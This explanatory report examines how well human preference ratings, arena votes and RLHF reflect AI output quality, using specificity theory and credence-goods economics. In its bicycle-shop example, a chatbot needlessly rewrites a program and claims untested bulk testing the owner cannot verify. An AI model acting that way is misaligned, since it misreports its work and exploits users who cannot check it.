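# When human preference ratings reliably reflect the quality of AI outputs

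## How human ratings of AI outputs are collected and used

AI developers rely heavily on human opinion to judge the quality of their systems' outputs. A preference rating is a person's judgement of an output, given as a choice between outputs, a score, or a thumbs up or down. The rater may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. Companies and researchers use these ratings to rank language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), train them and decide which version to release. In each case, they assume that the ratings reflect the quality of the outputs, but how closely the ratings do so varies by task.

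Suppose a user asks two chatbots why summer is warmer than winter. One explains in clear, well-ordered paragraphs that the Earth comes closer to the Sun in summer. This is wrong, since the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. The other correctly explains, in two flat sentences, that the tilt of the Earth's axis gives each hemisphere a higher sun and longer days for part of the year. The user does not know which answer is right, finds the first easier to follow and votes for it. The vote accurately records which answer the user preferred, but it does not show whether the reason was the clarity of the writing, the amount of detail or a belief the user already held about the seasons. It also does not measure correctness, although an astronomer's vote might.

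### Forms of rating

In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two outputs is better. The best-known collector of such comparisons is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Public sites where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and where their votes produce a ranking, are called "arenas" after it. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers side by side, continues the conversation if they wish, and then votes for one answer, a tie, or both as bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation cannot sway the visitor.

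Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked visitors to their site to compare answers rather than grade them because it is difficult to hold many different people to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. One of two poor answers still wins unless the visitor presses "both are bad", which adds an absolute rating to the comparison.

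An absolute rating judges one output against a standard in the rater's mind. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of an annotator who scores a sentence about Paris four out of five. Such scores are easy to store and average, but one person's four may be another's three. Some developers combine the two forms and ask how much better one answer is than the other. Anthropic's early research on its Claude models did this with an eight-point scale that had no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer even when the two seemed equal. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains models on ratings then keeps only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, and discards the degree of preference.

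The simplest rating is the thumbs up or down in a product, which gives a single bit of information about one answer. It takes almost no effort and comes from people using the product for a real purpose, but those who press the button may not be representative of all users. Companies also run comparisons inside products. OpenAI, for example, has shown ChatGPT users two answers from different test versions and asked them to pick one.

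### Ranking models and choosing releases

The public ranking is the most visible use of these ratings. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on 50 models. Arena's text leaderboard for November 22, 2026 listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). The platform also covers images, video, web search and software. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the platform's total at more than 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month (*$100M in eight months*).

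Developers also consult votes before releasing a model. Arena's *FAQ* says that some of the anonymous models on the site are unreleased versions, which developers submit under codenames while they decide what to launch. If a version meets the developer's own criteria and Arena's policy, its score joins the public leaderboard under the official name. By 2025 the site had hosted more than 300 of these pre-release tests, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. The company has also told its users that their votes have changed which models get released. It has a commercial reason to say so, since it sells evaluations to the same developers, but the tests would have little point if developers ignored the results.

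### Training from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that raters are likely to score highly. The account that made the method widely known is by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test. Before any rating took place, the contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. RLHF proper then ran in four steps:

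1. Outputs. The model produced several answers to each prompt. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI.
2. Ratings. The contractors ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst. The set of prompts for this step numbered about 33,000.
3. Reward model. The researchers trained a second model on those rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Given a prompt and an answer, this reward model returns a single number.
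4. Training. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The reward model scores answers in place of human raters because no company could pay people to read every answer that a model produces during training. Developers can repeat the cycle with new ratings of the improved model's answers.

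The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the people whose rankings had been used to train it. Ouyang and colleagues described the procedure as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. If those contractors had consistently chosen the distance answer about the seasons, the reward model would have learned to score it above the tilt answer.

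Votes from a public arena can also be used to train models. Arena (2026) reported in October that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on five million of its users' votes and on scores from explicit rubrics, and that the resulting model ranked second on Arena's own image leaderboard. Arena therefore used the same kind of votes both to help train the model and to evaluate it.

### From votes to scores

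A list of several million comparisons is not yet a ranking. Most arenas and reward models convert one into the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every competitor a score s and makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The probability that A wins against B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)), where the difference is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as A's lead grows the probability rises towards one without reaching it. If A has a score of 1.2 and B has a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the probability is 1 / 1.45, or about 0.69. The formula therefore predicts that A will win about 69 comparisons in 100.

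In practice, a computer starts with the votes and searches for the scores that make them most probable. If A has won 69 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 69/31, which is again 0.8. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. With many models, one set of scores has to fit all the votes. If a model C has a score of 0, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 77 times in 100, even if no user has ever compared the two. An arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair equally often.

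For its public leaderboard, Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings. The two highest scores on the text leaderboard in November 2026 were 1,527 and 1,520. By the formula, a seven-point gap means the leading model would win only slightly more than half of the votes between the two.

A reward model uses the same formula but scores a single answer instead of a whole model. In both cases, the score summarises votes and adds no information about truth. The basic example in the ranking code that LMArena published in December 2025 reads three columns of data, containing the names of the two models and the winner. The package has no step for checking answers, and it also includes examples that rank basketball teams and video game players.

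The summary also loses information, because the formula assumes one scale of quality and, in effect, one average voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, illustrates this with two imaginary electorates that compare six models, a to f. In the divided electorate, 60% of voters rank the models from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the mixed electorate, opinions are scattered, but 60% of voters still prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair. The formula therefore produces the same ranking, a to f, for both electorates. Yet every voter in the mixed electorate will find their favourite among the top three models, while 40% of the divided electorate will find the three they like least.

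### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same outputs agree. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies ideas from economic surveys to language models, describes it as whether an answer stays the same when the question is repeated. Validity is the degree to which ratings measure the quality that people take them to measure. To test validity, an analyst needs a criterion, which is an independent measure of quality such as a test result or a later outcome. In the economic surveys, where people say what they would pay for something, the criterion is what they actually pay.

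Ratings can be highly reliable and still wrong. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the seasons, most of them share the common belief about distance, and 90 vote for the distance answer. Another 100 people with the same belief would vote in much the same way, so reliability is excellent. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the distance answer 2.2 points ahead on its original scale, but astronomical measurement, the criterion here, contradicts the vote. The same 90 votes are perfectly valid as a measure of which explanation people find convincing, because validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from the rating.

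Checks of human preferences against separate measures of quality have given mixed results. With InstructGPT, preference and accuracy improved together. The contractors preferred its outputs to GPT-3's, and it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. In tasks such as summarising a given text, it invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

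Arena's own check was less encouraging. In July 2026, Arena compared its votes with a factual audit. Automated search agents examined more than two million claims from real conversations, including about 130,000 text comparisons, and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Across models, preference and factual accuracy had a positive but weak correlation. Arena called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's standing on one is a poor guide to its standing on the other. Arena's explanation was that checking facts is slow, so voters may not do it. The audit is imperfect because it relies on software for its verdicts and covers only claims that can be verified on the web, which were absent from about a quarter of the text comparisons. Still, it provides a check independent of the votes, which collecting more votes would not do.

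### Three meanings of quality

People often disagree about whether ratings "work" because they mean different things by quality. It can mean what the user likes now, what is correct, or what serves the user later. A short poem about a goldfish, one of Lambert's examples, has no correct version, so whether the user likes it may be most of what there is to measure. But a user can like an incorrect answer to the question about the seasons.

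Factual accuracy alone does not make a response useful either. Arena's audit would find no false claims in a chatbot's refusal to answer, but the refusal would not help the user. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. The company's adjusted ranking therefore gives factual accuracy a weight of 25% and bases the rest on votes. That weight is a judgement about how much each kind of quality should count, which could not be derived from the votes.

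A response may be correct and please the user without serving them well later. For example, a student who asks for the solution to a homework problem may receive a correct one, be pleased with it, and rate it that evening, then fail the exam weeks later for lack of practice.

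## Specificity of objectives, controls and effects

The student with the homework problem could see that evening that the solution was correct, but not whether it had helped them learn. Public services have long had the same problem. A water agency can tell within a day whether a repaired pump works, while a school may never find out whether its careers adviser gave good advice. Arturo Israel's *Institutional development* (1987) gives a general account of this difference. It is a World Bank book about why agencies and companies in developing countries often fail to make good use of their people and money. Israel calls the property that makes some work easier to control and evaluate "specificity".

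### Israel's definition

Specificity depends partly on how far people can state what the work involves, including its objectives, the methods for reaching them, and the controls and rewards that keep workers to them. It also depends on what happens when someone does the work well or badly. A commentary published by Project Syndicate quotes Israel as writing that greater specificity makes these effects more "intense, immediate, identifiable, and focused". In plainer terms:

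- intense effects make a large difference to someone
- immediate effects appear soon after the work
- identifiable effects can lead an observer back to the work that caused them
- focused effects fall on a few people or one activity, and do not spread thinly over many.

Ellerman (2001), in *Notes on Institutional Reforms*, gives Israel's three examples, with jet engine maintenance at the high end of specificity. A mechanic follows a manual that states what to inspect and how much wear to allow, and a colleague can check the result. Bad work may cause an engine to fail in flight, and investigators can often trace the failure to a particular part. The airline bears much of the cost.

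Tractor operation and repair come in the middle. Tractors have manuals too, but a tractor may break down because of a poor repair, a careless driver or old age, and the usual result is some lost working time. Educational counselling is at the low end. Nobody can specify the right advice for every pupil in advance. A pupil may take years to discover whether a course suited them, and by then teachers, parents and luck have also shaped the result.

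According to Ellerman, Israel found high specificity mostly in high technology, finance and industry, and low specificity in work that uses little technology and deals mainly with human behaviour. Tasks within one field can still differ widely in specificity. For example, visiting technicians can set up a stock market and train its staff, but regulating that market takes officials who will enforce the rules and courts that understand the cases. The same is true in AI, where "coding" and "health" each cover very different tasks.

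Israel introduced specificity as an alternative to the standard explanations for weak institutions. In his view, the nature of an activity determines its specificity, whatever management techniques an organisation uses. Hiring an engine workshop's managers would not make a counselling service as easy to judge as the workshop.

The Project Syndicate commentary partly disagrees, arguing that governments can raise the specificity of legal work by adopting simple rules that leave courts little discretion. This is plausible, but a rule covers only what its writer managed to state. For example, a user who wants a good cover letter can ask a chatbot for one that mentions three projects in under 300 words. Anyone can then check those two requirements, but it is still just as hard to judge whether the letter would persuade an employer.

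Ellerman describes a case in which officials mistook the easily checked part of a reform for the whole. Albania's government wanted modern companies like those elsewhere in Europe. A German foundation paid for an adaptation of French company law, and parliament quickly passed it. Officials could boast of European statutes, but the country lacked the lawyers, judges, accountants and regulators to apply them. It is much easier to verify that a parliament has passed a law than to establish that businesses have changed their behaviour. A person rating a business plan can make the same mistake by noting that it has a section on risks without asking whether those are the risks that matter.

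### Competition surrogates

For work of low specificity, Israel recommended outside pressure. Companies in a market face it from competitors, and he proposed "competition surrogates" to create similar pressure elsewhere. The Project Syndicate commentary lists several. A public body can compete with private firms that offer a similar service, or give work to subcontractors. It can be made accountable to clients who demand better performance, and politicians can act like shareholders when they set its budget.

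Ellerman connects the proposal to the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought bottlenecks and crises bring out abilities that a smooth plan would leave unused. If he was right, a manager does not have to specify good performance in detail, as long as something rewards it.

A public arena works like a competition surrogate. Developers cannot write down everything that makes an answer good, so they enter their models in a contest and let users judge the answers. The contest gives developers a reason to improve their models, but only in ways that users notice and reward.

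*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) cites research by Das and Hammer that found extensive over-treatment by private health care providers. Some gave steroid drips, which make patients feel better for a while and lead them to credit the provider, although the treatment has no real medical value. Private providers depend on patients who return and recommend them, so they already face the kind of pressure that a competition surrogate is supposed to create. In these cases, that pressure rewarded a feeling of improvement that patients could not distinguish from effective care.

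This seriously limits Israel's remedy. Pressure from clients can improve work that is hard to specify if the clients can recognise better work. If they can't, the pressure may only make providers better at appearing good.

### Fukuyama on transaction volume

In *State-Building* (2004), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama paired specificity with the number of transactions a service requires. The Mises Review's *Revenge of the Power Mongers* (2005), a hostile review of the book, quotes his definition of specificity as "the ability to monitor a service output". His examples resemble Israel's. An incompetent mechanic soon causes trouble, while high school guidance counselling has very low specificity. Fukuyama thought activities with low specificity and many transactions were especially difficult to control. The Project Syndicate commentary places central banking at the other extreme because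 it involves relatively few decisions and interactions.

Chatbots carry out very many transactions, and many of them have low specificity. The volume limits what the developer can check, though it does not make any single answer harder to rate. A company can pay specialists to examine some hundreds of conversations, but not all of them. Software can often check the rest when the task is specific, but it has no simple test for a task like career advice. Developers therefore have a strong reason to rely on users' votes for tasks where those votes may be least informative.

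Fukuyama also argues, in *Why there is no science of public administration*, that people can carry out someone's wishes only if that person knows what they want, and that an organisation's goals often emerge through dealings among its members. This problem arises before any checking, and users of AI can face it too. Someone who asks for a plan for their small business may discover only while reading the draft that they would rather have free evenings than a second shop. Their rating of the draft then partly reflects a goal they had not formed when they made the request.

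Fukuyama's remedy differed from Israel's. He rejected market-based solutions as politically impossible in most places, and argued that organisations get the best results from low-specificity work by relying on shared norms. A counsellor who cares about the profession's standards will try to advise well even if nobody can measure the advice. Applied to AI, this would favour the judgement of conscientious professionals over a popular vote. But the Mises Review quotes Fukuyama's warning that loyalty to a group can displace the interests of the wider organisation. Members of a profession might likewise agree on an answer that serves users badly.

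### Four questions about a task

Andrews and colleagues classify public tasks by asking four questions:

1. Does the task require many people or many transactions?
2. Does it require discretion, meaning judgements based on information that an outsider cannot easily verify?
3. Do the workers provide a service or impose an obligation?
4. Is there an accepted method, or do the workers have to innovate?

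The answers sort tasks into five types. They range from policymaking, which needs only a few people, to work the book calls "wicked hard", which needs many people to use their own judgement without an established method. As with Israel's scale, a single field contains several types. In education, delivering textbooks to schools is logistics, while a teacher has to adjust to each class and child.

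The question about discretion comes closest to Israel's idea. Andrews and colleagues compare vaccination with treating walk-in patients at a clinic. A nurse can usually decide on a childhood vaccine from the child's age and vaccination record, and a supervisor can verify both. A patient with chest pain needs different care from one with a sore knee, and choosing the right care depends on a diagnosis.

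Vaccination also shows that a task can meet one part of Israel's definition without meeting another. The rule is explicit and easy to check, so people can state the task almost completely, but they see little of what it achieves. The benefit is an illness that does not occur, so no parent can observe it in their own child, let alone trace it to a particular injection.

The distinction between services and obligations brings in what the client wants, which specificity leaves out. Andrews and colleagues think that feedback from the users of schools, clinics or roads can help to hold providers to account. They are much more doubtful about asking criminals how the police treated them, or judging tax auditors by customer satisfaction. Chatbots mostly provide services, but they also refuse some requests. A user who asks for help forging a signature will understand a refusal and may still vote against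 it. That vote is a poor measure of quality because the user's interest conflicts with that of the person whose signature they want to forge, not because hidden information misled the user.

### From detectable errors to accurate ratings

Israel's claim that specificity improves performance rests on a chain of premises, which one can reconstruct as follows:

1. People can state what the work should achieve, so they can recognise an error when they come across it.
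2. Errors have strong, quick and traceable effects, so somebody does come across them.
3. That person can correct the worker, withhold a reward or take their business elsewhere.
4. Workers and organisations respond by improving or by leaving the work to others.

If all four hold, performance should be better in specific tasks. The fourth allows two responses. Ellerman writes that a company either learns quickly to maintain aircraft well or does not attempt it, so the standard is high partly because those who would do it badly stay out.

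Any of the premises can fail. Andrews and colleagues describe a Brazilian agency that wanted safer workplaces but for years recorded only its inspectors' visits and the violations they cited, so it could not reward inspectors for improving safety. They also observe that public organisations often receive the same resources every year whether they perform well or badly. People may then detect errors without anything happening as a result.

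Even if the whole argument succeeds, it leads to a conclusion about performance. It requires that somebody finds the errors, but that person could be a supervisor or an accident investigator. A conclusion about users' ratings needs a further premise:

5. The user who gives the rating can find the errors too, and can do so before rating.

This premise is close to true for the post office. Andrews and colleagues point out that managers and customers both judge a postal clerk by whether the mail arrived. It also holds for a plumber clearing a blocked sink. It fails for many visits to a doctor. Patients know how they feel, but that is weak evidence of how well the doctor did, because some conditions improve without treatment and others persist despite the best available care.

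Jet engine maintenance is the clearest test, because it satisfies the first four premises about as well as any work can and still fails the fifth. Passengers never see the engine's inspection record, so they would probably rate the maintenance by the cabin, the crew and the arrival time. A safe flight is also weak evidence of good maintenance. Suppose poor maintenance raised the chance of a noticeable engine fault from one flight in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The worse airline would have ten times as many faults, but its passengers would notice nothing wrong on 9,999 of every 10,000 flights. An engineer with the inspection record could identify the worse airline without waiting for a fault.

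The engineer and the passenger are rating the same work, so the specificity of the task cannot explain the difference between them. Raters differ in what evidence they can examine before giving a rating. They must also understand that evidence, and an inspection record would mean little to most passengers.

Access cannot make up for low specificity either. A pupil who records a counselling session and plays it to other counsellors has all the evidence available at the time, but the evidence that could settle whether the advice was good is years away and may never be clear. Accurate ratings therefore need a task whose good and bad results differ, and a rater who can detect the difference. The main exception is when quality means what the user likes now. A reader of the goldfish poem can report their own enjoyment without a manual or an inspection record.

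### Six AI tasks

Israel wrote about institutions in developing countries, and the scores below are this report's own judgements based on his definition. "Controls" refers to whether a check exists that could separate good work from bad and so justify a reward. The last column, which is not part of specificity, describes the access an ordinary user has when spending a few minutes on the output before rating it.

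| Task | Objectives | Methods | Controls | Intense | Immediate | Identifiable | Focused | User's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to a failing program | High | Medium | High | High | High | High | High | High if they run it |
| Web page built from a description | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | High | High | High for what the page shows |
| Summary of the user's own document | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | High if they know the document |
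| Factual answer with citations | High | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Advice on a persistent symptom | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Long-term strategy | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The program repair scores highest. The user knows that the program crashes when it opens a certain file, and can open that file again after the repair. If it still crashes, they know within seconds that the repair failed. But they learn this only by running the program. Someone who compares two repairs by reading them, without running either, does not see whether the crash is fixed.

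A web page leaves more to taste, since "a cheerful page for a bakery" describes many possible pages. But the user can look at the result and press the buttons. They cannot see how the page handles the customer details it collects, and for that part of the task they have much less access, and the effects appear much more slowly, than the table suggests.

The person who wrote a document can judge a summary of it more easily than someone who wants the summary so they don't have to read the document. The writer will notice if an argument is missing. The other person could check each sentence of the summary against the text, but would have to read the whole document to find out what was left out.

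A factual answer resembles vaccination in that its objective and method are clear, but the effects of an error are slow to appear. A user given the wrong opening date for a museum may learn of the mistake only on finding it closed, and one given the wrong date for a battle may never learn of it. Users have medium access to a means of checking the answer, because the cited sources are only a click away but take effort to read. Arena suggested this effort as a reason for the weak link between its votes and factual accuracy.

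Advice on a persistent symptom can have very serious effects, and the evidence of whether it was good is poor. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who has had a cough for several weeks to rest and drink tea, and the cough goes away. The advice may have helped, or the cough may have been about to go away anyway. If the cough was an early sign of a serious illness, the harm from delay could take months to appear. Methods do not score low here because doctors have established ways to investigate a persistent cough. But the user rating the advice has no examination or test results to compare it with.

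The long-term strategy scores low on everything except the size of its effects. A five-year plan for a charity may succeed because a rich donor appears, or fail because a grant programme closes. Its effects are spread over staff, donors and the people the charity helps, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the rejected plan.

Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading, because a high score on one element does not always make up for a low score on another. Medical advice has intense effects, but their intensity does not help the user rate the advice if the effects appear too late or have several possible causes. It may even lead the user to give a confident rating, since someone who was badly worried will be grateful for any answer that calms them.

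### Predictions

If the scores are roughly right, users' ratings should agree with an independent measure of quality most closely on program repairs they have run and on the visible behaviour of web pages. Agreement should be next closest on summaries of documents the raters know. It should be weaker on factual answers, unless raters open the sources, and weakest on advice about symptoms and strategies. Evidence that ordinary users pick the better medical advice as reliably as they pick the working program would count heavily against this ranking.

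The pattern should also appear within a single task. Votes on web pages should reflect layout and working buttons better than they reflect code security. Two models that differ only in security would then receive about the same number of votes, however many people voted.

Specificity and access lead to different predictions about what would improve the ratings. If voters compare two program repairs by reading them, showing them which repair passes the tests should make their choices much more accurate, because the task was already specific and they lacked only the evidence. If voters are judging a charity's strategy, showing them all the documents behind it should help less. They might catch a mistake in the budget, but they still could not see how the plan will turn out.

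Waiting should help more in some tasks than in others. A visitor who has found the museum closed can correct an earlier rating of the chatbot's answer, because the error is obvious and easy to trace. After five years, the charity's trustees would know how the charity had fared, but they would still be arguing about how much the plan had contributed.

The predictions are easiest to test for the tasks at the top of the table, where a researcher can run the program and compare the result with the votes. They are harder to test for a strategy, because the features that make a plan hard for users to rate also make it hard to find a criterion to compare their votes with.

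## Qualities a user can see before use, after use, or never

A user can quickly tell whether a repaired program still crashes, but a charity may never learn whether a different five-year plan would have served it better. Economists classify the qualities of goods and services by when a buyer can judge them. This classification helps show what a preference rating can measure, because raters can respond only to what they could notice by the time they rate.

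### Search, experience and credence qualities

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970). A buyer can judge a search quality, such as whether a coat fits, before buying. An experience quality, such as the taste of a wine, becomes clear only in use. In "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973), Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot readily judge even after use. Their typical example was a repair service.

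Economists have since used "credence" in two ways, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but do notice whether they benefit. A driver knows that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, a quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. A shopper who wants organic carrots knows what to ask for but cannot taste whether the carrots are organic. A laboratory test might settle the question, but it would cost far more than the carrots. The second usage is more useful for ratings because it covers any quality that is too expensive or difficult for a user to judge.

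These classes fit qualities better than whole products. A bottle of wine, which Dulleck and colleagues list as an experience good, has a label that buyers can read in the shop, a taste they discover at dinner, and a history of pesticide use in the vineyard that they will probably never know. Nelson wrote of "search qualities" and "experience qualities" in *Advertising as Information*, and a survey of the field, *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), recommended applying the terms to attributes instead of goods.

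For AI outputs, the important moment is usually use rather than purchase, because many users don't pay for individual answers. An arena visitor who votes after reading two programs without running them has judged only their search qualities, the ones visible before use.

### Three qualities of one program

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks a chatbot for a small web program for customers to look up a repair by its booking number. The owner can see at once how the code is laid out, how long it is and whether comments explain each part. By running the program and typing in a booking number, the owner can see whether it finds the right repair. Some faults take longer to appear. A mistake in handling 29 February might not matter for years, but the owner will notice when the dates go wrong.

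Security is harder to judge. The program can display every repair correctly and still let a customer read a stranger's name and telephone number by changing one digit in the web address. Someone who copies the shop's records this way has no reason to tell the owner. A security specialist might find the flaw in minutes, but the owner might use the program for years without noticing it and give it five stars.

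The owner's five-star rating is good evidence about the program's layout and the behaviour the owner has seen, but it is evidence about security only if programs that look tidy and work well also tend to be secure.

### Why a credence quality stays hidden

A user of a service may not know what they needed, what they received, or what would have happened otherwise. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who understands cars can see whether it was worn out. Without it, the customer knows only that the car runs, and it would run just as well if the mechanic had replaced an engine that needed only a small adjustment.

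Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways in which an expert can exploit this:

- undertreatment, where the customer needs a complex service and gets a simple one
- overtreatment, where the customer gets a complex service although a simple one would have been enough
- overcharging, where the customer needs and gets a simple service but pays for a complex one.

The kind of cheating to expect depends on what the customer can check. If drivers pay only when the car works but cannot see the repair, a dishonest mechanic does a minor repair and bills for a major one. If drivers can see which parts the mechanic replaced, he has to do the unnecessary repair to charge for it. A partial check may therefore only change how the mechanic cheats.

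Even a good result may be misleading. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the examples of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early and a surgeon who removes a healthy appendix. The new brake shoes work as well as if the old ones had been faulty, and the patient does well after the operation. Conversely, a patient might give a careful dentist an unfairly bad rating because a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up has started to hurt.

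People who can judge a service may receive different treatment from those who can't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is consistent with surgeons operating unnecessarily on patients who can't tell whether they need surgery, although physicians and their families may also differ in their health or willingness to have surgery.

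The bicycle shop's owner could face the same difficulty. Suppose the booking page becomes slow, and the chatbot rewrites the whole program when changing one line would have fixed it. The owner is pleased that the page now loads quickly, but has much more new code to maintain. If the chatbot also claims to have tested the new version on a thousand bookings, the owner cannot easily tell whether it did.

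The economic model does not fit AI exactly, because it assumes that the expert knows what the customer needs and may profit from hiding it, and it ignores differences in experts' ability. A chatbot may rewrite the program because it failed to find the faulty line. But the owner sees the same fast page whatever the reason for the rewrite, and is likely to give the same rating.

### An experiment on hidden needs

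Dulleck and colleagues tested four possible remedies in an experiment with 936 students, who played as buyers or sellers for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, every buyer had an even chance of having a small or a large problem and did not know which. The seller found out once the buyer had agreed to trade. The seller could provide a cheap service, which cost the seller 2 points and solved only the small problem, or a costly one, which cost 6 points and solved either. Buyers earned 10 points minus the price if their problem was solved, and otherwise lost the price. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

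The researchers switched each remedy on or off, which gave 16 combinations:

- Liability required the seller to solve the buyer's problem.
- Verifiability let the buyer see which service the seller had provided, so the seller had to charge the price of that service.
- Reputation let buyers recognise sellers and remember their own dealings with them, but not other buyers' dealings.
- Competition let buyers choose among the four sellers after seeing their prices.

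The table gives the main results for seven of the combinations. Trade is the share of buyers who traded in an average round. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved. Undertreatment is the share of buyers needing the costly service who got the cheap one.

| Remedies in force | Trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
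| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |

Only liability worked, although standard theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough. Under verifiability, sellers were expected to charge 6 points for the cheap service and 10 for the costly one. They would then earn 4 points either way, so they would have no reason to cheat, and buyers could rely on that. In practice, the most common prices were 6 and 8, so sellers earned 4 points on the cheap service and only 2 on the costly one. Buyers could see which service they had received, but sellers still gained by providing the cheap service to buyers who needed the costly one.

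Reputation increased trade and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible, but it did not reduce undertreatment when no other remedy was in force, probably because a satisfied buyer learned little about the seller. Suppose half the sellers are honest, the other half always provide the cheap service, and half the buyers need nothing more than that. An honest seller satisfies every buyer, and a dishonest one satisfies half of them. After one good result, the probability that the seller is honest is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%, and after two it is 80%. If the bad service caused a noticeable problem in only one use out of 1,000, as a security flaw might, one good result would leave the probability at almost exactly 50%.

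Buyers did react when they noticed a failure. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, they traded 57% of the time in the round after receiving a sufficient service, and 32% of the time after undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, where buyers discovered the quality after every purchase. In those experiments, reputation made the market more efficient, and competition improved it further.

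Buyers in the experiment could not learn from each other, so it did not directly test public ratings. An arena combines the judgements of many thousands of users, who would soon expose a seller that failed half of them. But combining judgements would not reveal a fault that no user could detect.

### Ratings of products

Public ratings of consumer products can be compared more directly with a criterion. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein's *Navigating by the stars* (2016) compared average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bicycle helmets, sunscreen and smoke alarms, with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), the product with the higher user rating was also the better performer in only 57% of cases, compared with 50% expected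 by chance. The ratings also failed to predict resale value, which should be higher for products that last.

This is partly because buyers cannot see some of the qualities that the tests measure. TED's *Use online reviews to decide what to buy* describes a $300 child's car seat that scored lower for crash protection than a $50 one. Most parents never find out how well their car seat protects a child in a crash, but they do know its price. De Langhe and his co-authors found that people tend to rate the more expensive of two equally good products higher.

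Hidden qualities cannot explain everything, because the $300 seat also scored lower for ease of use, which parents experience every time they fasten it. But a parent who has used only one seat may not know that others are easier. De Langhe argued that accurate evaluation requires side-by-side comparison under the same conditions, with objective instruments. Pairwise comparisons of AI outputs meet the first requirement, unlike most online product reviews, but they don't provide objective instruments.

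The study drew several published replies. In *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, Winer and Fader (2016) considered the low correlation unsurprising, partly because buyers differ and use products in different circumstances. They also questioned whether the low correlation mattered, since buyers consult several sources and less correlated sources lead to better decisions. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) supports their first point. It found in controlled experiments that average ratings can help buyers who rank products in the same way but may not help when tastes differ, because the average mixes the experiences of people who need different products.

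The second point holds only if each source contains some information about the quality in question. A coin toss is uncorrelated with a thermometer reading, but it does not improve a measurement of temperature. If user ratings contain almost no information about crash protection, adding them to crash test results does not help a parent choose the safer seat.

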